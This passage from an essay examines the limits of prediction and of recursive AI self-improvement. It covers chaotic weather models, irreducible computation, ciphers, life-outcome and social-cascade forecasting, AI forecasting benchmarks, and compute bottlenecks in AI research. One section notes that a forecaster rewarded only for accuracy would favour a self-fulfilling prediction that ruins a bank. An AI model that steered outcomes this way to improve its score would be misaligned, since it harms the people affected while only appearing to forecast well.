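Machine-learning models may be especially unreliable for estimating their own limits. In their 2023 experiment, Selz and Craig ran several forecasts whose starting conditions differed by a thousandth of today's typical uncertainty, and measured the spread of the forecasts by the variance of the winds. In Pangu-Weather, this variance grew only about threefold in three days and ended up five orders of magnitude smaller than in ICON. Taken at face value, this would mean that better measurement could extend forecasts indefinitely.

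In 2026 Selz and Craig repeated the test with six machine-learning models. In ICON's finest-resolution version, the spread grew about 100,000-fold in 12 hours, mainly around rain and thunderstorms. None of the six models reproduced this growth in a physically consistent way. Several showed fast growth at first, but it came from numerical noise distributed evenly over the map, and it disappeared in two of them when they ran on a different type of processor.

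*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade in Probabilistic Machine Learning Weather Prediction Models* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems designed to produce forecasts with a realistic spread. The spread grew realistically for large patterns. For patterns about 400 kilometres across, one system started with far too little spread and never caught up. The other three started with as much spread as the physics-based model, so the test could not show whether they would have reproduced fast growth at that scale.

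Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the problem to training data that leave out small, fast motions. They tested this on a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast those variables well but missed the fast growth of errors. Networks of the same design trained on the full data reproduced the fast growth, but their forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. Its version with 24-hour steps has useful skill for 9.3 days. In its version with one-hour steps, error growth is closer to what physics predicts, but useful skill lasts only 2.0 days.

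Hassanzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models forecast better because they learn the average effect of small motions without carrying along the errors in those motions. The Pangu-Weather result could also have another cause. A model with one-hour steps feeds its output back into itself 24 times as often as one with 24-hour steps, so it has more chances to accumulate its own errors.

A self-improving system might use its best forecasting model to decide whether to invest in more sensors. If the model doesn't reproduce how fast small errors grow, it will predict large gains from measurements that would in reality barely improve forecasts. Scores on past forecasts would not reveal the mistake, because all of those forecasts started with much larger errors.

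### Processes without a shortcut

Some processes are hard to predict even for someone who knows the rules and the starting state exactly. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its later state with much less work than running it step by step.

Two of the cellular automata that Finzi and colleagues used show the difference. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite state of its left neighbour. After a million steps, a cell has the same state as the cell a million places to its left had at the start, because an even number of reversals cancels out. Rule 30 is just as short, but nobody knows a comparable formula for it. Direct simulation from a single "on" cell takes about 10^12 cell updates to find the middle cell's state after a million steps.

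Mathematicians have proved that some computations have no shortcut. In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns showed that more computing time always makes some further problems solvable, and that no program can solve those problems much faster. Solomonoff's method is uncomputable because no program can always tell which programs run forever, and the same problem arises in some idealized physical systems. In 1990 Cristopher Moore described a particle bouncing between mirrors whose path can simulate any computer. Even someone who knew the particle's exact starting position would have no general method for determining whether it will ever reach a given region.

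These proofs concern specially constructed problems, or methods that must work in every case. Proving that a particular natural process has no shortcut is much harder. Wolfram's claim about rule 30 is a conjecture, and in 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether finding the middle cell after n steps always takes at least about n units of work. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that if many processors working together could predict a related automaton, rule 110, extremely quickly, they could also solve extremely quickly any problem that an ordinary computer can solve efficiently. Most computer scientists doubt that processors could do this, but no one has proved it.

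Useful predictions can still be possible when a process is irreducible. A forecaster does not need a shortcut if a computer can simulate the steps faster than they happen in nature, as with weather models. A rough answer is also often enough. Engineers predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules, and a forecaster can predict that about half of rule 30's middle cells will be on without knowing which ones.

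### Problems that people make hard

Modern ciphers are designed to produce unpredictable output, and can stretch a 128-bit secret key into billions of bits that look like coin tosses. Anyone with the key can predict every bit, but without it the log loss is about 0.693 nats per bit, the same as for a fair coin.

A few hundred bits of the stream nevertheless contain enough information to predict the rest, because almost certainly only one key fits them. Solomonoff's ideal predictor would soon find that key. A real attacker who had to try all 2^128 keys, at 10^18 keys per second, would need about 10^13 years, several hundred times the age of the universe. Each extra bit of key doubles the attacker's work but adds almost nothing to the user's.

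No one has proved that attackers need to try so many keys. People trust such ciphers because many experts have looked for a better attack and failed to find one. A proof that any short-key cipher is secure would settle one of the central questions of computer science, because it would show that some problems with easily checked answers cannot be solved quickly. Security can also depend on the type of computer the attacker has. Several widely used systems rely on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and in 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could factor them quickly.

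One cipher, the one-time pad, has a proof of security. The sender combines each bit of the message with a separate random key bit and never reuses the key. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that the encrypted text then contains no information about the message beyond its length, because every message of that length fits it equally well. More intelligence or computing power therefore can't help an attacker who has only that text.

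The proof covers only correct use of the pad. During the Second World War, Soviet code makers issued some pages of key twice, and American codebreakers used the repetition to read some of the messages.

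## Forecasting people, events and other machines

Ciphers are designed to produce unpredictable output, but things that nobody designed to be unpredictable can also be hard to predict. Researchers who tried to predict how children's lives would turn out did only a little better than someone who guessed the average every time.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

In 2017 sociologists at Princeton University organized a contest to find out how well anyone could predict what happens to a family (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*). The data came from 4,242 families who had a child in a large American city around 2000. Each team received 12,942 variables per family, which interviewers had collected from parents, teachers and the children between the child's birth and age 9. For half the families, the teams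 also received six outcomes at age 15: the child's grades and perseverance, and whether the household had experienced eviction, hardship, a layoff or job training. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other families.

The organizers scored 160 teams by R², which is 0 for a forecaster who always predicts the average and 1 for perfect predictions. The best scores were about 0.2 for grades and hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R² of 0.2 means the typical error is 11 per cent smaller than it would be from guessing the average, and an R² of 0.05 means it is less than 3 per cent smaller. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the winners and beat many of the teams. The variables were the mother's ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, at age 9.

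For yes-or-no outcomes, this R² measures the improvement in the Brier score over always predicting the average rate. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns that this R² is hard to compare across outcomes of different frequency. Raw Brier scores are even harder to compare. Only about 6 per cent of the families had been evicted, so giving every family a 6 per cent chance would score 0.056, which looks excellent. An R² of 0.05 improves that only to 0.054.

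The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to each other than to the truth, and combining them barely helped. Every team found the same families hard to predict. A slightly better algorithm of the usual kind would therefore probably not have succeeded, but the results don't show whether luck or missing information was responsible, because all the teams learned from the same variables and families. The organizer Sara McLanahan said that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables, and that it was too early to know which (Princeton SPIA, 2020).

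Most other outcomes from the same study were also hard to predict. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, trained up to 15,160 models for each of 484 outcomes. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 per cent of the outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a model that used only one variable was 0.01. Height was among the most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.62, but a model that used only the child's sex and height at age 9 did just as well.

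Outcomes that combined several survey answers were somewhat easier to predict, with a median of 0.06 against 0.02 for the rest, presumably because combining answers cancels some of the noise in each. Cantrell and colleagues used standard methods and only about 2,100 families, and did not test newer models pretrained on many other tables of data. Their result is therefore strong evidence against large gains from trying more standard algorithms, but only weak evidence about what the best AI systems could do with much more data.

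### Why the predictions failed

To find out where the errors came from, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children's grades had been far above or below the winning model's prediction. They divide the expected squared error into two parts:

squared error = variation among people with identical data + error in estimating those people's average

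The second part is learning error. Lundberg and colleagues call the first part irreducible, but they mean that it can't be reduced using a given set of variables. A new survey question could reduce it, whereas no measurement could reduce the error in predicting when a radioactive atom will decay.

Some errors came from events after age 9. One girl's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and the girl later dropped out of school. A boy called Charles in the study attended an online school, and during the term when grades were measured he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, but the model had predicted 3.15. Other errors came from things the survey could have measured. An elderly neighbour got one girl ready for school every morning, and her average was 3.75 instead of the predicted 3.04. Another girl had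 answered that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest option on the survey, when the two were physically fighting.

These stories show that missing information and later events both matter, but they don't show how much of the error each causes. An interviewer who already knows that a child failed at school can nearly always find a plausible reason. Many other children must have lost a parent, or had a helpful neighbour, without such a large change in their grades. The interviews also didn't produce a short list of missing questions that would have fixed the predictions.

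According to the study's preprint, *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), data on more families would reduce the learning error but leave the other part of the error unchanged. More variables would reduce that other part but not the learning error, which they might even increase. If an expert narrowed the variables to 1,000 and considered only their separate and pairwise effects, a model would still have to estimate 500,500 numbers from 2,121 families.

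An AI with access to far more records could reduce both parts. It still could not have foreseen at Charles's ninth birthday that he would move to the basement years later. Much of this unpredictability comes from having to forecast six years ahead, since someone who checked on him during the term could have seen the problem at once.

### How far a post will spread

In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) tried to predict how many times users would repost a link on Twitter. Shortage of data was much less of a problem here, because they had 852 million posts from February 2015. The link's topic and source had almost no predictive value (R² below 0.05). Their best model reached an R² of 0.48 on posts with complete data, and the poster's average number of past reposts did almost as well on its own.

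Martin and colleagues then simulated a network of 7 million users in which each follower of someone who shares a post has the same chance of sharing it too. The researchers knew everything about a post's appeal and its author, and could run the same post a thousand times to see how much the result varied. With this perfect knowledge, R² was 0.93 if all posts were equally appealing. R² fell to 0.60 if their appeal varied by just 15 per cent, probably because more appealing posts also have much more variable results. Errors in estimating a post's appeal also lowered R². In one setting, increasing the error from 20 to 30 per cent cut R² from 0.8 to below 0.6.

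The simulation shows how much unpredictability chance could create by itself, which makes an R² of 0.48 seem less like a failure of method. But its designers built in that chance by making each simulated follower decide at random. A real follower's decision might depend on something a better-informed forecaster could know, such as what they read that morning.

In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let thousands of people download unknown songs from a website. They divided the people into eight groups, each of which could see only its own download counts. All eight groups started with the same songs and no downloads, yet different songs became hits. One song finished first in one group and 40th of 48 in another, and no amount of information about the songs could have predicted both results. Quality still mattered, since the very best songs rarely did badly.

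Prediction becomes easier once the process is under way. *Modeling Morphology of Social Network Cascades* (2013) reports over 90 per cent accuracy in predicting whether a Twitter cascade would pass a given size after observing its first steps. This is easier than predicting the exact size, so the figure cannot be compared with an R² of 0.48. Martin and colleagues also note that such a forecast comes too late to help anyone decide what to post.

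### AI forecasters against people

Most professional forecasting looks weeks or months ahead and allows the forecaster to read the news. The main test of AI systems on this kind of work is *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a regularly updated set of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites and ask, for example, whether a politician will leave office by a certain date. A program generates the rest from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on the investment firm Bridgewater's system, argues that some of the questions, such as those about chess ratings, have little practical relevance.

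In the first comparison with people, which used 200 questions in 2024, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.096. The general public scored 0.121 and the best language model 0.122. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, published scores adjusted for the difficulty of the questions. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.131, GPT-4.5, from early 2025, scored 0.101, and the superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95 per cent range from December 2025 to January 2028.

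The human scores come from 2024, so the comparison depends on the adjustment for question difficulty. Some AI entrants are also given the current market price, and can score well by repeating the human traders' estimate. *AIA Forecaster* claimed in November 2025 that its system had already matched the superforecasters, but the system did worse than market prices on a harder set of questions from busy markets.

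AI systems have also improved in forecasting contests. The forecasting website Metaculus headed its report on the first quarter of 2025 "Pro Forecasters Crush Bots". That summer, a system from the British start-up Mantic came eighth among more than 500 entrants in the site's seasonal cup, and by September 2026 an AI system had reportedly won one of these cups.

One win is weaker evidence of skill than it sounds. Suppose a contest has 60 questions about events that each have an 80 per cent chance of happening. About one time in eight, a forecaster who always says 70 per cent will get a better Brier score than one who correctly says 80 per cent. With hundreds of entrants, the winner will usually have been lucky as well as good. The rise from clear losses against professionals to finishes near the top is more informative than the ranking in any one season.

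### What made the forecasts better

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) makes it possible to separate some of the causes. The researchers started with GPT-5.1 with a search engine, a system that often gave contradictory forecasts. For instance, it might give a candidate a better chance of winning by 5 points than of winning by at least 1. Another language model wrote related versions of every question, and GPT-5.1 forecast them all. A smaller model then read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning and revised the probabilities. The researchers had trained this smaller model on the outcomes of earlier questions, with extra penalties for contradictions and for moving too far from the original forecasts.

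| What Yuan and colleagues did with the forecasts | Brier score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Used them unchanged | 0.152 | |
| Averaged ten attempts at each question | 0.142 | −6.6% |
| Moved them to the nearest consistent set of probabilities | 0.147 | −2.8% |
| Had an untrained model reconcile them | 0.158 | +4.0% |
| Had the trained model reconcile them without seeing the reasoning | 0.148 | −2.7% |
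| Had the trained model reconcile them after reading the reasoning | 0.138 | −9.3% |

These scores are worse than GPT-4.5's 0.101 because the questions and the scoring were different, not because forecasting had deteriorated.

ForecastBench only accepts forecasts made before anyone knows the result, but Yuan and colleagues made theirs after the fact, so they used several safeguards against leaked answers. Their test questions came from May to July 2026, after the release of the model they trained and after GPT-5.1's training data ended. Their training questions had all resolved before March 2026, and the search engine returned only articles dated before each question's release. The date filter is the weakest safeguard, since a website can update an article and leave the old date on it.

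Averaging helps by removing random variation between attempts. If ten attempts lower the score by 0.010, unlimited attempts would lower it by only about 0.011, so ten attempts already capture nearly all of the gain. A system that contradicts itself is also failing to use information it already has. The trained model produced more than 80 per cent fewer contradictions by every measure. However, the same training also penalized contradictions, so the table does not separate the effect of training on outcomes from the effect of that penalty.

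The improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, 23 per cent in about two years, was much larger than any gain in the table. It reflects everything OpenAI changed between the two models, such as the amount of text, the computing power and the training method. *AIA Forecaster* says good search is arguably the most important part of a forecasting system. Search supplies new facts, so a gain from it doesn't show how much a system could improve by itself.

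None of these systems was an example of recursive self-improvement, because people designed each one, chose what to train it on and decided which version to keep. The closest case is a 2025 experiment in which Benjamin Turtel and colleagues had small language models write several lines of reasoning about each question, then trained them to prefer the reasoning that had come closer to the actual outcome. The models produced their own training text, but ranking it still required real outcomes. Forecasts improved by 7 to 10 per cent.

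That marking limits how fast a model can get better at forecasting. Yuan and colleagues trained on questions released over nearly a year, and more computing power would not have produced the next year's answers any sooner. Older events are less useful for training because a modern model has probably read how they ended. A developer can get around this by training a model only on text from before some date, but that model also lacks everything written since.

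### Forecasts that change what they forecast

People often react to predictions about themselves, which can limit how accurate a published prediction can be. Suppose a traffic service publishes the chance that a mountain road will jam. If it announces less than 50 per cent, drivers set out and the road jams nine times in ten. If it announces 50 per cent or more, they stay at home and the road jams one time in ten. Every possible announcement is therefore wrong. The best expected Brier score is 0.25 (lower is better), which anyone could get by always saying 50 per cent, without knowing anything about the road. If the service kept its forecast secret and drivers set out as usual, it could forecast 90 per cent and get an expected score of 0.09.

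If people's behaviour changes continuously with the prediction, at least one public prediction will come true, as Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed in 1954. Suppose the chance of a jam is 0.9 − 0.8p when the service announces p. Announcing 50 per cent then makes the chance 50 per cent, so the forecast is correct, but its expected score is still 0.25.

Other forecasts come true because people believe them. Suppose a bank has a 99 per cent chance of failing if a trusted system announces that failure is likely, because depositors will withdraw their money, and a 5 per cent chance otherwise. Announcing either 99 per cent or 5 per cent would match the resulting probability, but the first has an expected Brier score of 0.010 and the second 0.048, where lower is better. Training that rewarded only accuracy would therefore favour the forecast that ruins the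 bank, even though its better score is no sign of better foresight.

Opponents have a simpler defence: they can act at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses by rolling a die loses only a third of the time on average, however intelligent the other player is. People are poor at inventing random sequences, so a good program can beat someone who doesn't use a die. Once people know how good the program is, they have a reason to use a die. Traders create unpredictability without intending to. If enough of them expect a share price to rise tomorrow, they buy the share today, and the price rises today instead.

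### Predicting oneself and one's equals

A self-improving system would benefit from predicting what its next version will do. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in an Effective Altruism Forum essay that no simple procedure can determine whether a highly intelligent system will behave safely. If one existed, the system could run it on itself and learn the result of its own deliberation in advance. But they argue that no intelligent system can know that result with certainty without going through the reasons.

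They admit that this last claim rests on intuition, and it depends heavily on the word "certainty". A person can be nearly certain of refusing an absurd offer before thinking it over, and a check that was right 99.9 per cent of the time would be very useful. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also discuss a stricter result, by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether it will cause harm. They note that the same reasoning shows that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, yet engineers still build reliable calculators.

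David Wolpert, who proved the no-free-lunch theorem, gave exact limits in *Physical limits of inference* (2008). His definitions cover anything that answers questions, including a computer, a measuring instrument or a person:

1. Let U be the set of all possible histories of the universe. A device has a setup X(u) and a conclusion Y(u) in every history u. The setup includes the question it is answering. The conclusion is either yes or no, and each occurs in at least one history.
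2. Let G(u) be some feature of the history with at least two possible values. The device infers G if, for every value g, it has a setup in which it answers yes in exactly those histories where G(u) = g.
3. Two devices are distinguishable if every setup of one can occur together with every setup of the other.

The first result is that no device can infer its own conclusion. To do so, it would need a setup for the question "Is your answer no?", and it would have to answer yes exactly when it answers no.

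The second is that two distinguishable devices cannot infer each other's conclusions. If they could, the first would have a setup in which its answer always matches the second's, and the second would have a setup in which its answer is always the opposite of the first's. Both setups can occur together, and then the answers would be both the same and different, which is impossible. So among any number of mutually distinguishable devices, at most one can infer all the others.

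These results hold under any laws of physics and with any amount of computing power, but they are narrow. A device fails to infer a feature if there is even one question about it that the device is not guaranteed to answer correctly, so the theorems set no minimum for a forecaster's average error. A device that cannot infer its own conclusion could still predict rain perfectly. The second result rules out only that two systems can each predict the other, so a stronger system could still predict a weaker one.

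Prediction gets harder in practice when many capable systems act in the same world. A rival with a copy of a predictor could deliberately make its predictions wrong, as the second program does in Legg's proof. Even friendly AI systems would make old records less useful by changing how companies trade or how people find news. A forecaster's scores could therefore fall even as it improves, because the events it has to predict are getting harder. No one has measured how large this effect would be.

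### Steering instead of predicting

An agent that can influence events may not need to predict them far ahead. Suppose random currents push a boat about 1 kilometre off course every hour. A forecaster on shore predicting its position 100 hours ahead will typically be wrong by about 10 kilometres, because the total of independent errors grows with the square root of time. A captain who corrects the course every hour will typically arrive within about 1 kilometre of the harbour, without knowing the later currents in advance.

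Intelligent opponents can be predictable in the same way. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. A spectator who can't guess its next move can still expect the move to bring it closer to winning. Charles's mother didn't need a forecast either. When she realized what was happening in the basement, she ended it, and his grades recovered.

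This is a good reason to doubt that a limit on long-range forecasting would also limit what a powerful AI could achieve. The captain still has to predict what the rudder will do and act in time. Corrections every ten hours would leave the boat about 3 kilometres off course. Steering also requires a rudder, which for an AI means money, access or people willing to act on its advice. Some events, like the death of a parent, can't be undone. If two captains are fighting over the same rudder, each needs to predict what the other will do.

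## Computing power as a limit on AI research

AI researchers find better training methods partly by thinking and partly by testing. To test an idea, they train trial models with and without it and compare the results, which takes a great deal of computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went into experiments and 10 per cent into the final training of its models. If AI systems took over the thinking, a laboratory might soon have far more research labour, but no more chips for testing its ideas.

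### What extra thinking is worth

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input to research can replace another. Economists often build it into a formula like this one, where σ is the elasticity and the two inputs have equal weights:

output = (½ × labour^r + ½ × compute^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

Let labour and computing power both start at 1, so output also starts at 1. AI systems then raise research labour 100-fold while the computing power for experiments stays fixed. If σ is 0.5, r is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.005 + 0.5), or about 2. If σ is 2, r is 0.5 and output rises to (5 + 0.5)², or about 30.

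| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | No limit |

Fixed computing power puts a ceiling on output if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1, making them complements, but not if it is above 1, making them substitutes.

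Even if computing power limits the pace of research, that limit can be high. For an elasticity of 0.83, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* gives a maximum of about 30 times the current pace, which would fit a decade's work into four months. But the table shows that 100 times the labour gives only a sixfold gain at this elasticity, so a laboratory would need far more than that to get near the maximum.

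Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates the pace of research with a simpler formula, labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Its elasticity of substitution is 1, and it gives labour slightly more weight than computing power. Raising labour 100-fold with computing power fixed multiplies output by 100^0.55, or 12.6. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the essay, trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30-fold, and considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Across that range, the same 100-fold increase in labour multiplies output by 4 to 25.

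In Greenblatt's formula, more labour means that everyone works faster. Having 100 times as many researchers would help less than having the same researchers work 100 times faster, because they would duplicate some of each other's work. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, expects AI agents to duplicate work too, and to do so more as more of them work on a task. Economists allow for this by raising research effort to a power below 1. If that power is 0.5, the 30-fold gain at an elasticity of 2 shrinks to 5.5-fold.

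Budgets provide a rough check on the exponents. In a formula like Greenblatt's, a company that spends efficiently gives each input a share of the budget equal to that input's exponent. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of developing models. An exponent of one third would reduce the gain from 12.6-fold to 4.6-fold. However, pay reflects the value of adding another researcher, and making the existing researchers faster is worth more.

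AI systems doing research also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. A laboratory that wanted 100 times the labour might therefore have to run fewer experiments. The worked case leaves out this trade-off.

### An estimate from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how laboratories divide their spending. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, computing power and the cost of renting chips.

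Their method estimates the elasticity from how much companies changed their computing power per researcher as computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If the relative price of computing halves and the elasticity is 2, a company that minimizes its costs will use four times as much computing power per researcher and spend a larger share of its budget on computing. If the elasticity is 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much and spend a smaller share.

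When Whitfill and Wu measured raw computing power, they got an elasticity of 2.58, which would make labour a good substitute for it. But useful experiments may have to grow with the models they are meant to improve, so Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis using the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. Each of these experiments cost more over time, because the largest training runs had grown faster than chips had become cheaper. The second analysis gave an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative value, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

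The choice between the two versions determines whether their model allows an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware. In the model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to A^φ × effort^λ. If φ is below 1, each percentage gain takes more effort than the last. The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. Once AI systems can replace researchers, the same chips can run more copies of these systems as algorithms improve, so labour grows in proportion to A. Growth is explosive if the overall exponent on A exceeds 1, as with p in Bostrom's equation. The last column uses made-up values, φ = 0.5 and λ = 0.7.

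| Elasticity | Overall exponent on A | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | φ | 0.5 |
| Exactly 1, with equal weights | φ + λ/2 | 0.85 |
| Above 1 | φ + λ | 1.2 |

So with the same φ and λ, an elasticity of 2.58 leads to an explosion but an elasticity near zero does not. Whitfill and Wu think it fairly implausible that φ alone exceeds 1, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

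The data are too weak to choose between the two answers. Laboratories rarely disclose how much computing power they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of the amount used for training. This ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. It conflicts with the estimate that experiments took 90 per cent, although the two sources may define training differently. If the ratio is wrong by the same factor every year, the error doesn't matter, but if the true ratio changed over time, the second result could be badly distorted. The assumption also makes the number of large experiments constant, but the second version needs to measure how that number responds to the price of those experiments.

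The second version accounts for 98 per cent of the variation in the data, compared with 86 per cent for the first. The better fit is not evidence for the second version, because research computing is a fixed share of training computing, so the same numbers appear on both sides of the equation.

Whitfill and Wu report qualitatively similar results in all their robustness tests, but when they calculated the price of computing differently, the elasticity in the first version fell from 2.58 to 0.89. The standard error is about 0.1, so the elasticity could be on either side of 1, the value at which the conditions for an explosion change.

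No newer estimate has resolved this. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes both Whitfill and Wu, called the result inconclusive in September 2026 and listed no other estimate of this elasticity. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, published in October 2026, presents a model that leaves out experimental computing and describes this as an important limitation. The closest newer figure is from Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems. He infers an elasticity of at least 0.5 between coding and other research work from the growth in Anthropic's code output. That figure measures how easily one kind of labour can replace another, so it doesn't show whether labour can replace chips.

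Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. A cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both. Doubling would be a weak test, though, because research output is hard to measure precisely. With equal weights on labour and computing power, doubling labour alone would raise output by 33 per cent at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and by 46 per cent at an elasticity of 2. Ten times the labour would raise output 1.8-fold or 4.3-fold, a difference that would be much easier to detect.

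### Improvements that depend on scale

If better methods help small and large models equally, researchers can find them by testing small models, which takes little computing power. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined whether past improvements helped both equally. An earlier study had estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023.

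Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known improvements from a small language model and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Most of the improvements had reduced the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. Their savings also overlapped, so together they gave a factor of 7.9, rather than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate savings.

They then trained models of different sizes, up to 29 million parameters, to compare the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed 7.9 times less computing power to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to the training runs of 2023:

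| Change | Saving in computing power at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and text | 3.7 times |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times |
| Total | about 3,360 times |

The savings from the first two changes depend on the scale of the training run, and they make up 88 per cent of the total savings, measured logarithmically. For a run of 10^16 operations, which is tiny by current standards, all the changes together would reduce the computation needed by a factor of only about 20.

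If most progress is of this kind, it will slow when training runs stop growing, however many researchers there are. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training computing and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 10, improving A from 1 to 10 raises capability from 10 to 100, but improving A further has no effect until T grows. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines another extreme, in which progress in algorithms depends only on experimental computing.

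The 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation from very small models. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that LSTMs might scale better if tuned thoroughly at every size. Their total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000, and they did not test improvements in training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most software progress, and says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change existing estimates by nearly a factor of ten. The evidence that scale mattered is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular percentage.

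### Getting more from the same chips

Forethought argues that labour can probably replace computing power more easily in AI research than in the industries economists usually study. One reason is that researchers can run smaller experiments. If a model a thousandth of the usual size gives the same answer, a laboratory can run 1,000 tests with the computing power it would have used for one. But Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed saving like this leaves the elasticity unchanged. To keep making up for scarce chips, AI systems would have to find ways to learn from ever smaller experiments.

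Small tests mislead when a method's relative efficiency changes with scale. Suppose a new method is 20 per cent less efficient than the old one in a small test, but its relative efficiency doubles with every hundredfold increase in computing power. With 10,000 times the computing power, it would be 3.2 times as efficient as the old method, but a laboratory that relied on the small test would have rejected it.

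Researchers can reduce this risk by testing a method at several small sizes and extending the trend. Gundlach and colleagues detected the transformer's growing advantage this way, using models that a single modern chip could train. The transformer was also nearly eight times as efficient in their easier comparison, so nobody would have overlooked it.

Extrapolation has also gone badly wrong. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published a scaling law which implied that developers should use most of any extra computing power to train larger models, and relatively little to train on more text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues showed that model size and text should grow together. Later researchers traced the error partly to the 2020 study's small models, and partly to how it counted parameters and set up the training runs. Following the 2020 advice seemed to do little harm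 at the sizes Kaplan's team tested, but it wasted more computing power as models grew.

A laboratory can also save computing power by choosing its experiments better. If only one idea in 20 works, a researcher who could always pick it out in advance would need a twentieth of the tests, and better judgement couldn't reduce that further. Choosing is harder when improvements overlap, because a method that helps on its own may add nothing to the others. Ten candidate improvements have 1,024 possible combinations. Lambert doubts that AI agents will handle this well soon, because current automated research mostly improves one measure at a time, while the best researchers make many ideas work together.

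Fewer bugs would help in a similar way. If mistakes in the code ruin 30 per cent of all experiments, eliminating them would give 43 per cent more useful results from the same chips. A laboratory that lost only 5 per cent of its experiments to bugs would gain very little. Faster code also allows more experiments on the same chips, but only until there is no waste left to remove.

Laboratories with few chips might show how far skilled research can make up for scarce computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If companies with so much less computing power stay close to the leaders, their researchers' skill may be the reason. But they can also keep up by copying published methods and training on the output of the leaders' models, which would not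 help a laboratory that was already ahead.

### Adding more chips

The supply of computing power is growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. At that rate, the stock would grow a hundredfold in just under four years.

Suppose a laboratory already has 100 times its original labour, and its experimental computing then grows 3.3-fold in a year. Its research output rises from 2 to 6.4 times the original level if the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 0.5, and from 30 to 35 times if it is 2. If chips are the bottleneck, one year of ordinary growth in their supply increases output more than the hundredfold rise in labour did.

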